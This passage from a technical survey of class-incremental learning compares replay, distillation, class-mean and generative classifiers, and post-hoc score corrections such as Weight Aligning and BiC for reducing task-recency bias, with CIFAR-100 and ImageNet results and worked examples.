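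On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the two losses together raised final accuracy from 37.6% to 46.1% for learning without forgetting, and from 48.5% to 53.7% for replay with distillation. With ten tasks, the gains were 1.1 and 3.7 points. The losses add almost no computation to training.

The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than the evidence for the method. Normalising scores across classes is meant to restore the balance between old and new classes. This step alone improved replay by 3 to 4 points, but it improved learning without forgetting by only 1.2 points with five tasks and made it 2.1 points worse with ten. Gao and colleagues also show that the output weights of old and new classes became more similar in length, but weight length is an unreliable measure of the bias. All the tests used a single random class order.

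### Dark experience replay

Dark experience replay (DER) stores the network's scores along with each image and later penalises any change in them. DER++ also replays the label. With $s_k$ for the stored scores and $K$ for the total number of classes, the DER++ loss is

$$L = L_{\text{current}} + \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (z_k - s_k)^2 + \beta L_{\text{replay}}$$

where the last two terms are averages over stored images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights. Without the last term, this is DER.

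The gradient of the matching term for class $k$ is $2\alpha(z_k - s_k)/K$. Unlike the distillation gradient, it depends on each score separately, so the matching term resists a shift of all old scores relative to the new ones. The cross-entropy gradient fades once the network has memorised the stored image's label and gives "cat" a probability near 1, but the matching term keeps acting until every score is back at its stored value.

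The scores that matter most are those of classes the network had not yet learned when the image was stored. DER's output layer has a unit for every class from the start. When DER stores a cat image before learning cows, training has already pushed the "cow" score down because "cow" has never been the right answer. Later, training on cows raises the "cow" score on cat images too, and the matching term pulls it down again.

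Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, tested this on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 500 stored images and 50 passes over each task. DER++ reached 37.6% accuracy. When they removed the matching term only for classes learned after an image was stored, accuracy fell to 22.5%, although an offset applied after training recovered most of the drop. When they restored the term but replaced every stored score for those classes with −2, accuracy stayed within one point of the original. The stored scores for later classes therefore carry almost no information, and the term helps by keeping those scores low on old images.

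Matching the scores of later classes raised accuracy on older tasks by 17.8 points but lowered it on the latest task by 8.9 points.

The stored scores do matter for classes that the network already knew. Deng and colleagues left the correct class's score unchanged and swapped the other scores among classes of the same task, which lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. A high "dog" score on a cat image reflects the resemblance between cats and dogs, and the network loses that information if the score moves to "lorry".

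DER's results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, even though DER matches scores even more strictly, because it applies the penalty to stored images, where the old network's prediction is usually right, and includes the new classes. Learning without forgetting leaves out the new classes and applies the penalty to new images, where the old network's prediction is always wrong.

DER needs no copy of the old network, but it must store one extra number per class with each image. In this form, it also needs an output unit for every class from the start.

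### A comparison with one pass over the data

Lin and colleagues compared many of these methods on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. The networks started from random weights and made one pass over the data, with ten new and ten stored images per step. Final accuracy in percent, averaged over ten class orders, was:

| Method | 100 stored images | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain replay | 9.0 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
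| DER++ | 10.5 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| SS-IL | 13.0 | 16.1 | 19.5 | 21.9 |
| ER-ACE | 12.1 | 15.7 | 19.7 | 23.1 |
| DLER | 14.4 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 25.1 |

Training without stored images gave 5.9%. SS-IL and ER-ACE, which stop new images from lowering the scores of old classes, beat plain replay at every store size, while DER++ was hardly better than plain replay. One likely reason is that, with a single pass through the data, DER++ stores an image's scores when the network has only just processed it for the first time, so the scores contain little about how classes resemble one another. The number of passes also affects ER-ACE. With 500 stored images, it beat plain replay by 5.2 points here and by 12.8 points in the 50-pass experiments by Deng and colleagues.

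In DLER, a method proposed by Lin and colleagues, the loss for new images uses a score that depends only on the angle between the features and a class's output weights. The loss for stored images also uses the ordinary score, which depends on the length of the weights and the output bias as well. Training on new images therefore can't directly raise the scores of new classes by lengthening their weights or increasing their output bias, but training on stored images can raise the scores of old classes in both ways. In a test with two tasks of 50 classes and 5,000 stored images, an earlier version of the method ended with weights of average length 2.52 for old classes and 1.51 for new ones. Compared with plain replay, it raised accuracy on old classes from 17.7% to 30.9% but lowered accuracy on new classes from 36.9% to 28.1%.

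Lin and colleagues also reported separate accuracies for old and new classes for four methods in the ten-task setting, and the table below includes three of them. They used 1,000 stored images and a network with one extra layer, which lowered overall accuracy somewhat. The last row is again the earlier version of DLER, applied only to the output layer.

| Method | All classes | Newest 10 classes | Older 90 classes |
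| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain replay | 15.6 | 50.5 | 11.7 |
| ER-ACE | 18.9 | 17.3 | 19.1 |
| Two kinds of score | 19.6 | 34.7 | 18.0 |

ER-ACE gained 7.4 points on old classes and lost 33.2 on new ones. Overall accuracy still rose because 90 of the 100 classes were old. At these accuracies, ER-ACE would improve overall accuracy only if old classes made up more than 82% of the test. Using two kinds of score gave nearly the same gain on old classes with about half the loss on new ones.

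Equal accuracy on old and new classes may also not be the right target. After a single pass, the network has seen each new image only once, but it has replayed images of older classes for several tasks. An unbiased network could well be less accurate on the newest classes because it has had less time to learn them.

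## Classifying by class averages or class models

Separated softmaxes, balanced batches and distillation all keep an output layer whose scores depend on which classes the network trained on together and how recently. Another approach builds a template for each class from that class's images alone, for example by averaging their features, and assigns a test image to the class whose template fits it best. Classes from different tasks then don't have to appear together in training, because the comparison happens at test time.

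### Nearest class mean

The simplest template for class $k$ is the average feature vector of its examples $P_k$. An image goes to the class with the nearest average:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|} \sum_{x' \in P_k} \phi(x') \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_k \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

Suppose there are only two features, and the averages are $(2, 0)$ for cats and $(0, 2)$ for dogs. A cat with features $(2, 1)$ is at a squared distance of 1 from the cat average and 5 from the dog average, so the answer is "cat". Adding cows, with an average of $(4, 3)$, adds a third squared distance of 8 and doesn't change the other two. An image from an old class can still be misclassified as a new class if the new class's average is nearer, but adding the new class can't lower the old class's score.

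This is closer to an ordinary output layer than it looks. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2 = \mu_k^\top \phi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the predicted class. The rest is a linear score with weights $\mu_k$ and output bias $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2$. Both are computed only from images of class $k$, whereas training with cross-entropy also changes a class's weights and output bias on images of other classes.

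All of this assumes that the features do not change. If training on cows shifts the features of every cat by $(1, 1)$, the image above moves to $(3, 2)$. Its squared distance is now 5 from the old cat average and 2 from the cow average, so the answer changes to "cow". Recomputing the cat average with the new features would give $(3, 1)$, at a squared distance of 1, so the answer would still be "cat".

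*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) therefore stores images and recomputes the class averages after every task. It uses the output layer only to train the features, on stored and new images with a distillation loss. It picks the stored images one at a time, keeping their average as close as possible to that of the whole class. When the store has to shrink, it drops the images it picked last.

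### Two classifiers on the same features

To see what the class averages contribute, Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks in the same way on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images, and compared classifying by the averages with classifying by the network's own outputs. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the sequence. The last column uses averages of all the training images, which a real learner could not keep.

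| Classes per task | Network outputs | Averages of stored images | Averages of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 36.6 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 50.9 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.7 |

The choice between output weights and class averages hardly matters with two tasks of 50 classes, but it changes accuracy by 20 points with fifty tasks of two classes. Each new task changes the features, and Rebuffi and colleagues argue that the output weights then no longer match them, while recomputed averages do. With averages, the errors were also spread almost evenly over early and late classes.

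Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, compared the two classifiers after every pass over the data. Accuracy on old tasks often plunges when a new task begins and then partly recovers, which is the "stability gap" of the title. They trained networks with ordinary replay on CIFAR-100 in five tasks, again with 2,000 stored images, and changed only the way of classifying:

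| Measure | Output layer | Class averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| Largest relative drop on old tasks during a new one | 54.0% | 23.9% |
| First-task images assigned to the last task | 80% | 33% |
| Last-task images assigned to the last task | 97% | 72% |

The share of old images assigned to the newest task grew from task to task when the output layer classified them, but stayed low throughout when class averages were used.

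This is cleaner evidence of a fault in the output layer than retraining that layer on all the data, because the averages used no images beyond those the network already had. Some bias remained, though, as averages assigned 33% of first-task images to the last task, compared with 12% after joint training on all classes. Part of this difference may arise because the averages used all 500 images for each of the newest classes but only about 25 for each older class. Averaging all the training images raised final accuracy further, to 38.8%.

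### Rough averages and stale averages

An average of only a few images tends to give scores that are too low. Suppose every image's features have length 1, and the true class mean has squared length $m^2$. The average of $n$ random images then has an expected squared length of $m^2 + (1 - m^2)/n$. The extra length points in random directions, so rescaling the average to length 1, as iCaRL does, reduces its similarity to other images of the class by a factor of about

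$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + (1 - m^2)/n}}$$

For $m^2 = 0.3$, the factor is 0.83 with five images and almost 1 with 500.

*Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026) measures this effect on aircraft, cars, birds and dogs, with five training images for each new class. The new classes' averages were 72% to 87% as similar to test images as accurate averages would have been. The classes learned first needed almost no correction, so the error made new classes less likely to be predicted, the opposite of task-recency bias. In iCaRL, the error would make old classes less likely to be predicted, because their averages come from few images, but it should be smaller because iCaRL chooses images whose average is close to that of the whole class.

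A method that stores no images cannot recompute the averages of old classes. In *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features of the first task's classes changed as pretrained networks learned later tasks. They shifted and rotated the old features to fit the new ones as closely as possible, then recorded the remaining mismatch. On CIFAR-100, the mismatch exceeded 0.1, their limit for roughly linear change, from the second task on and rose to between 0.35 and 0.40. Correcting each old average with a single shift may therefore not be enough, because the shape of the class changes too.

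Their remedy keeps several points per class, each tied to a stored image, and moves each point as that image's features change. It improved all seven methods in which it replaced the original classifier. The mismatch alone doesn't show how much a stale average lowers accuracy, since a class can change shape and still lie nearest to its own average. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) instead limits which weights later classes can change and measures distances only along features already in use.

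### A generative model for each class

An average leaves out how the images of a class vary. A generative classifier learns a model $p(x \mid k)$ of the images in each class $k$ and applies Bayes' theorem:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\, p(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\, p(j)}$$

Suppose the cat model gives an image a likelihood of 0.006 and the dog model gives it 0.002. If both classes are equally common, the probabilities are 75% and 25%. Adding an equally common cow class whose model gives the image 0.004 changes the probabilities to 50% for "cat", 17% for "dog" and 33% for "cow". The cat and dog likelihoods don't change, so "cat" is still three times as probable as "dog".

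*Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* relates this to class frequencies. The latest task's data misrepresent the class frequencies $p(k)$ but not $p(x \mid k)$, the distribution of inputs within each class. One can estimate $p(k)$ by counting how often each class occurs, or assume that all classes are equally common. Learning the class models is also a task-incremental problem, because the label determines which model to train and each model can have its own weights.

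In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues included both a generative classifier and iCaRL. Final accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative classifier | 93.82 | 46.83 |
| iCaRL | 92.49 | 37.83 |
| Replay | 88.79 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | 98.17 | 49.78 |

On CIFAR-100, the generative classifier came within 3 points of joint training without storing any images. Its models were variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers and reconstruct it. They modeled features from the frozen layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, which was easier than modeling pixels. iCaRL barely beat replay on CIFAR-100 with 100 stored images per class, and its advantage was clear only when relatively few images were stored.

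Van de Ven and colleagues left the template methods out of the domain-incremental tests because splitting a problem by class helps only when the classes are new. When cats appear again in a new domain, the existing cat template has to change. If indoor cats average $(2, 0)$ and outdoor cats average $(0, 2)$, the combined average of $(1, 1)$ may represent neither group well.

The same generative models could instead produce examples for replay, but that works less well. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier trained only on samples from the models reached 33.8% in the 2021 paper, while classifying with the models directly reached 49.6%. Direct classification is slow, however, because every test image has to go through every class's model. The main results used 10,000 random samples per class to estimate each likelihood, though a single sample still gave 45.0%.

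Likelihoods share a scale in principle, because each model spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible inputs. In practice, a badly trained model can give low likelihoods even to inputs from its own class. To test whether separately trained models can work together, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, trained one image generator on five ImageNet classes and another on five more. Together, the two classified 77.4% of images correctly among all ten classes. A standard network trained on the two sets of classes in sequence classified 41.2% correctly and got every image from the first set wrong.

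The scores were evidently comparable enough for two models, but this is a small test. A final round of training also lowered the likelihood of images under wrong labels, so classes within a task were trained against each other. In a separate test with 100 classes, the generative classifier needed about 1,100 times as much computation per image as a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and was slightly less accurate (89.3% against 91.9%).

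### Prediction error as a score

Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning*, replaced the generative model with something much easier to learn. They start from a network $h$ with random weights that never change. For each class, a small network $g_k$ learns to reproduce the outputs of $h$ on images of that class. A test image goes to the class with the lowest error:

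$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \lVert g_k(x) - h(x) \rVert$$

The outputs of $h$ are meaningless, but a network trained to reproduce them only for images of cats does so well mainly for images that resemble cats. Training another network on cows can't change the cat network's errors, because the two share no trainable weights.

Zając and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. The table gives final accuracy in percent after one pass over the data, with 500 stored images for replay. The replay models learned CIFAR-10 as a sequence of five tasks and CIFAR-100 as a sequence of ten.

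| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class averages of raw pixels | 27.7 | 10.0 |
| Generative classifier | 42.7 | 19.7 |
| Prediction error | 58.9 | 26.5 |
| Replay | 57.5 | 11.4 |
| Joint training | 74.2 | 34.9 |

A more elaborate form of replay did slightly better than the prediction-error method on CIFAR-100, reaching 28.6% accuracy. When each task brought only a single class, plain replay fell to 40.6% on CIFAR-10 and 5.1% on CIFAR-100, while the methods with one template per class were unaffected. Joint training with 50 passes over the data reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 73.7% on CIFAR-100, far above any of these methods.

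Prediction errors from different networks have no common scale, and a network that trains for longer tends to make smaller errors on everything. Suppose a cat image has an error of 0.3 under the cat network and 0.5 under the cow network. If extra training halves all the cow network's errors, its error on this image falls to 0.25, and the image is misclassified as a cow. When Zając and colleagues doubled the number of images in one CIFAR-10 class and halved it in another, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 29.0%. Giving every class the same number of training steps raised it to 55.8%.

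With balanced data, the scores were already comparable across classes. Multiplying each class's errors by a constant raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, even when the constant was chosen on the test set. Another drawback of separate networks is that nothing the network for cats learns can help the one for dogs.

### Frozen pretrained features

Class averages don't become outdated if the features never change. For skin lesions, *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) proposes freezing a large pretrained network and computing the average of each new class without any training. Yi and colleagues describe classifiers based on class means as the de facto standard in class-incremental learning.

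Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, also record how each class varies. They use frozen features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and give class $k$ the score

$$s_k(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k|$$

where $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the class's features. The first term measures distance relative to how widely the class spreads, and the second stops widely spread classes from winning too often. Take a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1 for cats, and mean 3 and variance 9 for cows. At a value of 1.2, the first term alone gives $-0.72$ for "cat" and $-0.18$ for "cow". With the second term the scores are $-0.72$ and $-1.28$, and "cat" wins.

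Because a covariance estimated from few images is unreliable, TAP mixes it with a covariance shared by all classes. The shared part changes whenever new classes arrive, so old scores shift a little, but nothing in the formula favours recent classes. Across nine datasets, TAP had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, both after the last task and over the whole sequence, without storing images. It also matches each image with text descriptions of the classes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the means and covariances.

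When the features are frozen, the means and covariances after the last task are exactly what they would have been if all classes had arrived at once. Accuracy still depends on how good the features are. Averages of raw pixels don't depend on the order of the classes either, but they classified only 27.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The results in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* fit this. Without pretraining, the generative classifier reached 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.1% for joint training. On CORe50, with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, it reached 70.8%, compared with 71.9% for joint training. A much simpler classifier, with one mean per class and a single shared covariance, did just as well on CORe50. The datasets differ, and joint training on CORe50 used the same frozen features, so the 1-point gap doesn't include any accuracy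 that training the features further might have added.

Features learned from a narrow first task are a poor substitute for features from broad pretraining. In the ten-class ImageNet test by Chen and colleagues, a method that froze its features after the first five classes got 83.2% on those classes but 61.6% on the next five.

Using class averages on frozen features therefore moves most of the difficulty into pretraining, where the network can learn from a broad collection all at once. This works well for everyday objects, many of which probably appeared in CLIP's training data and so are new only to the classifier. If new classes differ in ways that the pretrained features don't capture, the features need more training, which can again make the old averages inaccurate.

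## Correcting scores after training and what errors remain

One can also keep the output layer and correct its scores after training, instead of replacing it with class averages. The correction takes very little compute, but it can't bring back information that the features have lost. The accuracy it recovers also gives some idea of how much of the error came from biased scores.

### Offsets from class frequencies

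The simplest correction applies the prior-shift formula. If all classes are equally common in the test, the formula amounts to

$$z'_k = z_k - \log \pi_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) describes this as post-hoc logit adjustment. It requires only the class counts. With 500 images of each new class and 20 of each old one, it raises the old scores by 3.2 relative to the new ones. The counts have to match what the network actually trained on, though, so a fixed share of stored images in every batch calls for a different offset.

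Aggarwal, Popescu and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Calibration Methods for Imbalanced Class Incremental Learning*, tested this correction on ImageNet, faces and landmarks, each with 1,000 classes split into ten tasks. They removed training images at random to make the classes unequal in size. With 5,000 stored images, the correction raised average accuracy over all tasks after the first from 38.7% to 45.0% on ImageNet, from 81.4% to 85.4% on faces, and from 84.3% to 88.0% on landmarks. With 20,000 stored images, the gain on ImageNet was only 3.3 points, as one would expect when old and new classes are closer in size.

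Two older methods, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, fit a separate curve to the scores of each class. They lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 23.5% and 31.4%, probably because the old classes had too few images to fit a curve.

Dividing by class frequencies raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet from 0.21 to 0.55. Since accuracy was 45%, the network must have been almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. This overconfidence may come from how Aggarwal and colleagues converted the corrected values back into probabilities, rather than from the division itself. They also tried multiplying the old scores by the ratio of the average new score to the average old score, which raised accuracy to only 41.6% but left the gap at 0.22.

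Class counts predict the bias imperfectly. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* points out that a network generalises poorly from a few images, so the correct formula has an extra, unknown term for each class. For a class with no stored images, the offset is infinite.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) avoids the infinite offset by using the network's own average predictions instead of the training frequencies. If a quarter of the images are cats but the network gives "cat" an average probability of only 5%, the method multiplies the probability of "cat" by 5 and rescales. On two collections with very unequal class sizes, this improved existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Those networks learned all classes at once, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for classes that disappear from training.

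### Weight Aligning

Weight Aligning, the method proposed in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, gets its correction from the output weights. After each new task on CIFAR-100, the weight vectors of new classes were much longer than those of old ones, which tends to give new classes higher scores. The method multiplies the weights of all new classes by

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average length of old weight vectors}}{\text{average length of new weight vectors}}$$

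which multiplies their scores by $\gamma$ as well. (The paper mostly leaves out output biases.) The correction needs neither images nor class counts.

The original test used five tasks of 20 classes and 2,000 stored images. Final accuracies in percent were:

| Training | Before | After Weight Aligning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 42.9 | 59.2 |
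| Joint training | 70.1 | – |

Distillation appeared useless before the correction but added 8.4 points after it. It had helped the network tell old classes apart, but this made little difference while the new classes outscored all of them. Without distillation, the correction closed 28% of the gap to joint training, compared with 60% when distillation was used. The accuracy recovered therefore depends on how well the network can still tell old classes apart.

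With distillation, giving all weight vectors the same length during training instead of correcting them afterwards reached only 46.0%. According to the paper, this is because a restricted output layer forces the features to change more, and a bias in the features is harder to correct.

The method relies on classes with longer weight vectors getting higher scores, which isn't always true. In the network that Lin and colleagues examined, the old classes had the longer weight vectors, but the network favoured the new classes. For that network, $\gamma$ would be 1.12, which would raise any positive new-class score further. Even a $\gamma$ below 1 raises negative scores, so a score of −2 becomes −1 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. Keeping all output weights positive prevents negative scores if the features are non-negative, and it improved accuracy on ImageNet-100.

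When only a few new classes arrive, $\gamma$ depends on few weight vectors. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) warns that full alignment may then rescale the scores too much. It uses an adjustable mixture of the original and the aligned weights instead.

### A scale and a shift fitted on held-out images

BiC (bias correction), the method that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates the bias from images the network has not trained on. It leaves the old scores alone and changes the new ones:

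$$z'_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{for an old class} \\ \alpha z_k + \beta & \text{for a new class} \end{cases}$$

After ordinary training, the network stays frozen while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjusted to minimise the cross-entropy loss on a small set with the same number of images from each class. Training images would be misleading because the network may have memorised the stored ones and so classify them correctly despite the bias.

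On CIFAR-100 in five tasks, Wu and colleagues held out a tenth of the stored images, which by the last task was only two or three per old class. The correction raised final accuracy from 40.3% to 56.7%, compared with 60.9% when they retrained the output layer on all the data. This two-number correction achieved about four fifths of the gain from retraining the whole layer, which suggests that most of that gain came from removing the bias.

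Held-out images can't be used to train the features. When Wu and colleagues held out four tenths of the stored images, accuracy reached only 51.2%. Weight Aligning needs no held-out images, which may be one reason it did better on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. With Weight Aligning, the correct class was among the top five answers for 81.1% of images, compared with 73.2% for BiC and 44.0% for iCaRL. On 10,000 people's faces, BiC reached 88.0% and iCaRL 65.6%. These results predate the general use of pretrained networks.

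BiC applies the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to every new class, so it can't correct for differences in their sizes. In the ImageNet tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, it reached 41.3% accuracy when class sizes varied moderately, compared with 38.7% for uncorrected replay. When class sizes varied more, BiC reached only 24.5%, compared with 29.9% for uncorrected replay. BiC also trains with distillation, so the correction may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

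The table shows the results of applying the three corrections to made-up scores for cat, dog, cow and horse, in that order. Cat and dog are the old classes. The offset is 3.2, Weight Aligning uses $\gamma = 0.75$, and BiC uses $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = -1$.

| Correction | Image of a cat | Answer | Image of a cow | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4, 1, 5, 2 | cow | 3, 0, 6, 2 | cow |
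| Offset from class counts | 7.2, 4.2, 5, 2 | cat | 6.2, 3.2, 6, 2 | cat |
| Weight Aligning | 4, 1, 3.75, 1.5 | cat | 3, 0, 4.5, 1.5 | cow |
| BiC | 4, 1, 3.5, 0.8 | cat | 3, 0, 4.4, 0.8 | cow |

The offset is too large here, since any value between 1 and 3 would have given two right answers. None of the corrections changes whether cat scores higher than dog or cow scores higher than horse, so none could help if the network had mistaken the cat for a dog.

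### Correcting scores during the test

Methods that store no images of old classes have none to hold out for correcting the scores. In *Adaptive Retention & Correction*, Chen, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) instead use the unlabelled test images, because these include old classes.

When the network assigns a test image to an old class with high confidence, one correction method treats that answer as the correct label and takes one training step on the output layer, which strengthens that old class.

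If the network chooses a new class, they compare its confidence $c$ with $\hat{c}$, the highest probability that an old class would get if softmax covered only the old classes. When $c/\hat{c}$ is below a threshold, they assume that the image belongs to an old class. For the cat in the example, $c$ is 70% and $\hat{c}$ is 95%, a ratio of 0.73. For the cow, $c$ is 93% and $\hat{c}$ is 95%, a ratio of 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would catch the mistake on the cat and keep the correct answer for the cow.

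The method then has to choose a task for the image. After $t$ tasks, it computes a score for each task $i$:

$$S_i = \max_{k \in \text{task } i} \frac{e^{z_k / \tau^{\,t-i}}}{\sum_{j \in \text{tasks } 1 \text{ to } i} e^{z_j / \tau^{\,t-i}}}$$

The method compares each task only with earlier ones, so high scores for later classes can't lower that task's probability. Early tasks have an advantage because they are compared with fewer others, and a temperature $\tau$ above 1 offsets it by lowering their probabilities. The method picks the task with the highest $S_i$ and then that task's highest-scoring class.

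Chen and colleagues added the procedure to eight methods, all using a pretrained vision transformer. With ten tasks, final accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. The smallest gain was 0.7 points, and the largest was for iCaRL on ImageNet-R, which rose from 61.0% to 67.6%.

On ImageNet-R, the assumption about confident old-class answers was right 88.4% of the time, and the assumption about doubtful new-class answers 71.9%. For iCaRL, 7.4% of test images fell below the threshold, and 86.5% of those were old images that the network had assigned to new classes. Correcting them all would have added about 6 points, but this step alone added only 1.9, so probably fewer than half of them ended up in the right class. Even after ruling out the newest task, the network still has to choose among all the older classes.

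The output layer keeps changing during the test, so the prediction for an image can depend on which images came before it. The method would also have little to learn from if few old classes appeared.

### Using an offset to measure bias

Deng and colleagues used a correction to find out which errors come from biased scores. They write final accuracy as

$$J = C - X$$

where $C$ is within-task accuracy and $X$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly within their task but assigns to another task. If a network gets 80% of images right within their tasks but sends 45% of all images from that group to the wrong task, its final accuracy is 35%. An offset for a whole task can change $X$ but never $C$.

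They add a single number $b$ to the scores of the last task's classes. They choose $b$ so that the average probability given to the last task equals that task's share of the test set, which is 10% with ten equal tasks. In the main experiment, they fitted $b$ on 500 images, five per class, withheld from training. Fitting $b$ requires knowing the task's share but not the labels of individual images.

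In the example with one cat and one cow, the new task's share is 50%, but the network gives the new task probabilities of 73% and 95%. Setting $b \approx -2$ changes these to 27% and 73%, which average 50%, and makes both answers right.

The main experiment repeated the earlier DER++ tests on CIFAR-100 with new networks, again with 500 stored images. Deng and colleagues trained the ordinary method and three altered versions eight times each. The table shows by how many points each alteration lowered final accuracy, before and after every network got its own offset.

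| Alteration | As trained | After the offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No matching of stored scores for later classes | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| −2 in place of every stored score for later classes | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Stored scores of known classes swapped within each task | 4.3 | 4.0 |

"Later classes" are those the network learned after it stored the image. Without matching, their scores rise on old images, and the offset repairs most of the damage. Swapping the scores of known classes does a different kind of harm. This harm is smaller at first, but the offset repairs little of it, so it is the larger of the two once the bias is gone.

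The network without matching for later classes was 5.0 points more accurate than the ordinary one when both chose only among the true task's classes, so its low final accuracy came entirely from choosing the wrong task. Swapping scores lowered this within-task accuracy by 12.4 points. Final accuracy fell by only about a third as much, because many of the affected images would have gone to the wrong task anyway.

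With a separate offset for each task, the network without matching did 2.5 points better than the ordinary one. Matching the scores of later classes seems mainly to keep scores balanced between tasks, but it also seems to make the network somewhat worse at choosing between classes within a task.

Two other networks gave similar results. With a ResNet-32, the performance drop from removing the matching went from 6.1 points to −1.6, so the altered network was now the better one. The drop from swapping scores increased slightly, from 3.5 to 4.2. With a narrower version of the original network, the drop from removing the matching went from 10.6 to −0.6, and the drop from swapping scores went from 3.4 to 3.2.

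Making the weight vectors of all tasks equally long did not have the same effect as the offset. Without the matching, DER++ did 15.2 points worse before this change and 15.7 points worse after it. For DER, the gap fell from 23.7 points to 15.1. This procedure differs from Weight Aligning, which rescales only the new classes after every task, but the result is further evidence that weight length is a poor measure of the bias.

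An old image's scores for later classes can also carry useful information if the network updates them. X-DER, a variant of DER, rewrites these scores once it has learned the later classes. After the network has learned to recognize cows, for example, the "cow" score on an old image can reflect a real resemblance to a cow. Replacing the rewritten scores for the task being learned with their average lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 43.2%.

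### Replay methods after the same correction

Deng and colleagues also compared four standard replay methods, with 32 runs each. For this comparison, they fitted the offsets on one part of the test set and scored the rest, repeating this for each part in turn. Fitting on only 500 images gave nearly the same differences between methods.

| Method | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy after the offset | Lead over plain replay |
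| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain replay | 21.8% | 36.0% | – |
| ER-ACE | 34.6% | 36.3% | 12.8 → 0.3 |
| DER | 35.2% | 40.9% | 13.5 → 4.8 |
| DER++ | 37.0% | 41.7% | 15.2 → 5.7 |

ER-ACE, which stops new images from lowering the scores of old classes, loses nearly all of its lead over plain replay once scores are corrected by adding a single offset after training. Plain replay with this offset even beats uncorrected ER-ACE and DER, so comparing uncorrected accuracies can give a misleading ranking.

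DER and DER++ keep a lead of about 5 points, which more flexible corrections hardly reduce. Their within-task accuracy is 2.9 and 3.4 points higher than that of plain replay, whereas ER-ACE's is 2.0 points lower. Matching stored scores evidently helps the network keep distinguishing the old classes. ER-ACE can still be more convenient, because it needs no held-out images and no knowledge of how common each task will be.

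The effects of distillation can be divided similarly. In another experiment, new networks learned CIFAR-100 from 50 labelled images per class and a teacher that had learned only half of the classes. Deng and colleagues split the teacher's predictions into the total probability of each half and the distribution within each half. Imitating the totals lowered accuracy by 9.7 points before an offset was applied, but by only 0.1 points after it. Imitating the distributions within each half raised accuracy by 6.1 points before the offset and 6.4 points after it. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' argument that a teacher's predictions are misleading for classes it has never learned but useful for those it has.

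### How much of forgetting is bias

Chen and colleagues froze a pretrained network's features and trained only the output layer, one task at a time. Accuracy hardly dropped when each task had its own output layer and the right one was chosen at test time, but it dropped severely when all tasks shared one layer. Since the features never changed, the researchers conclude that bias in the output layer is the only possible cause of the severe drop.

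Frozen features rule out feature forgetting, but classification was also easier for the separate layers because they chose only among the classes of the true task. Some of the difference could come from classes in different tasks that the features don't separate well, or that the output layer never learned to compare, and an offset would correct neither problem.

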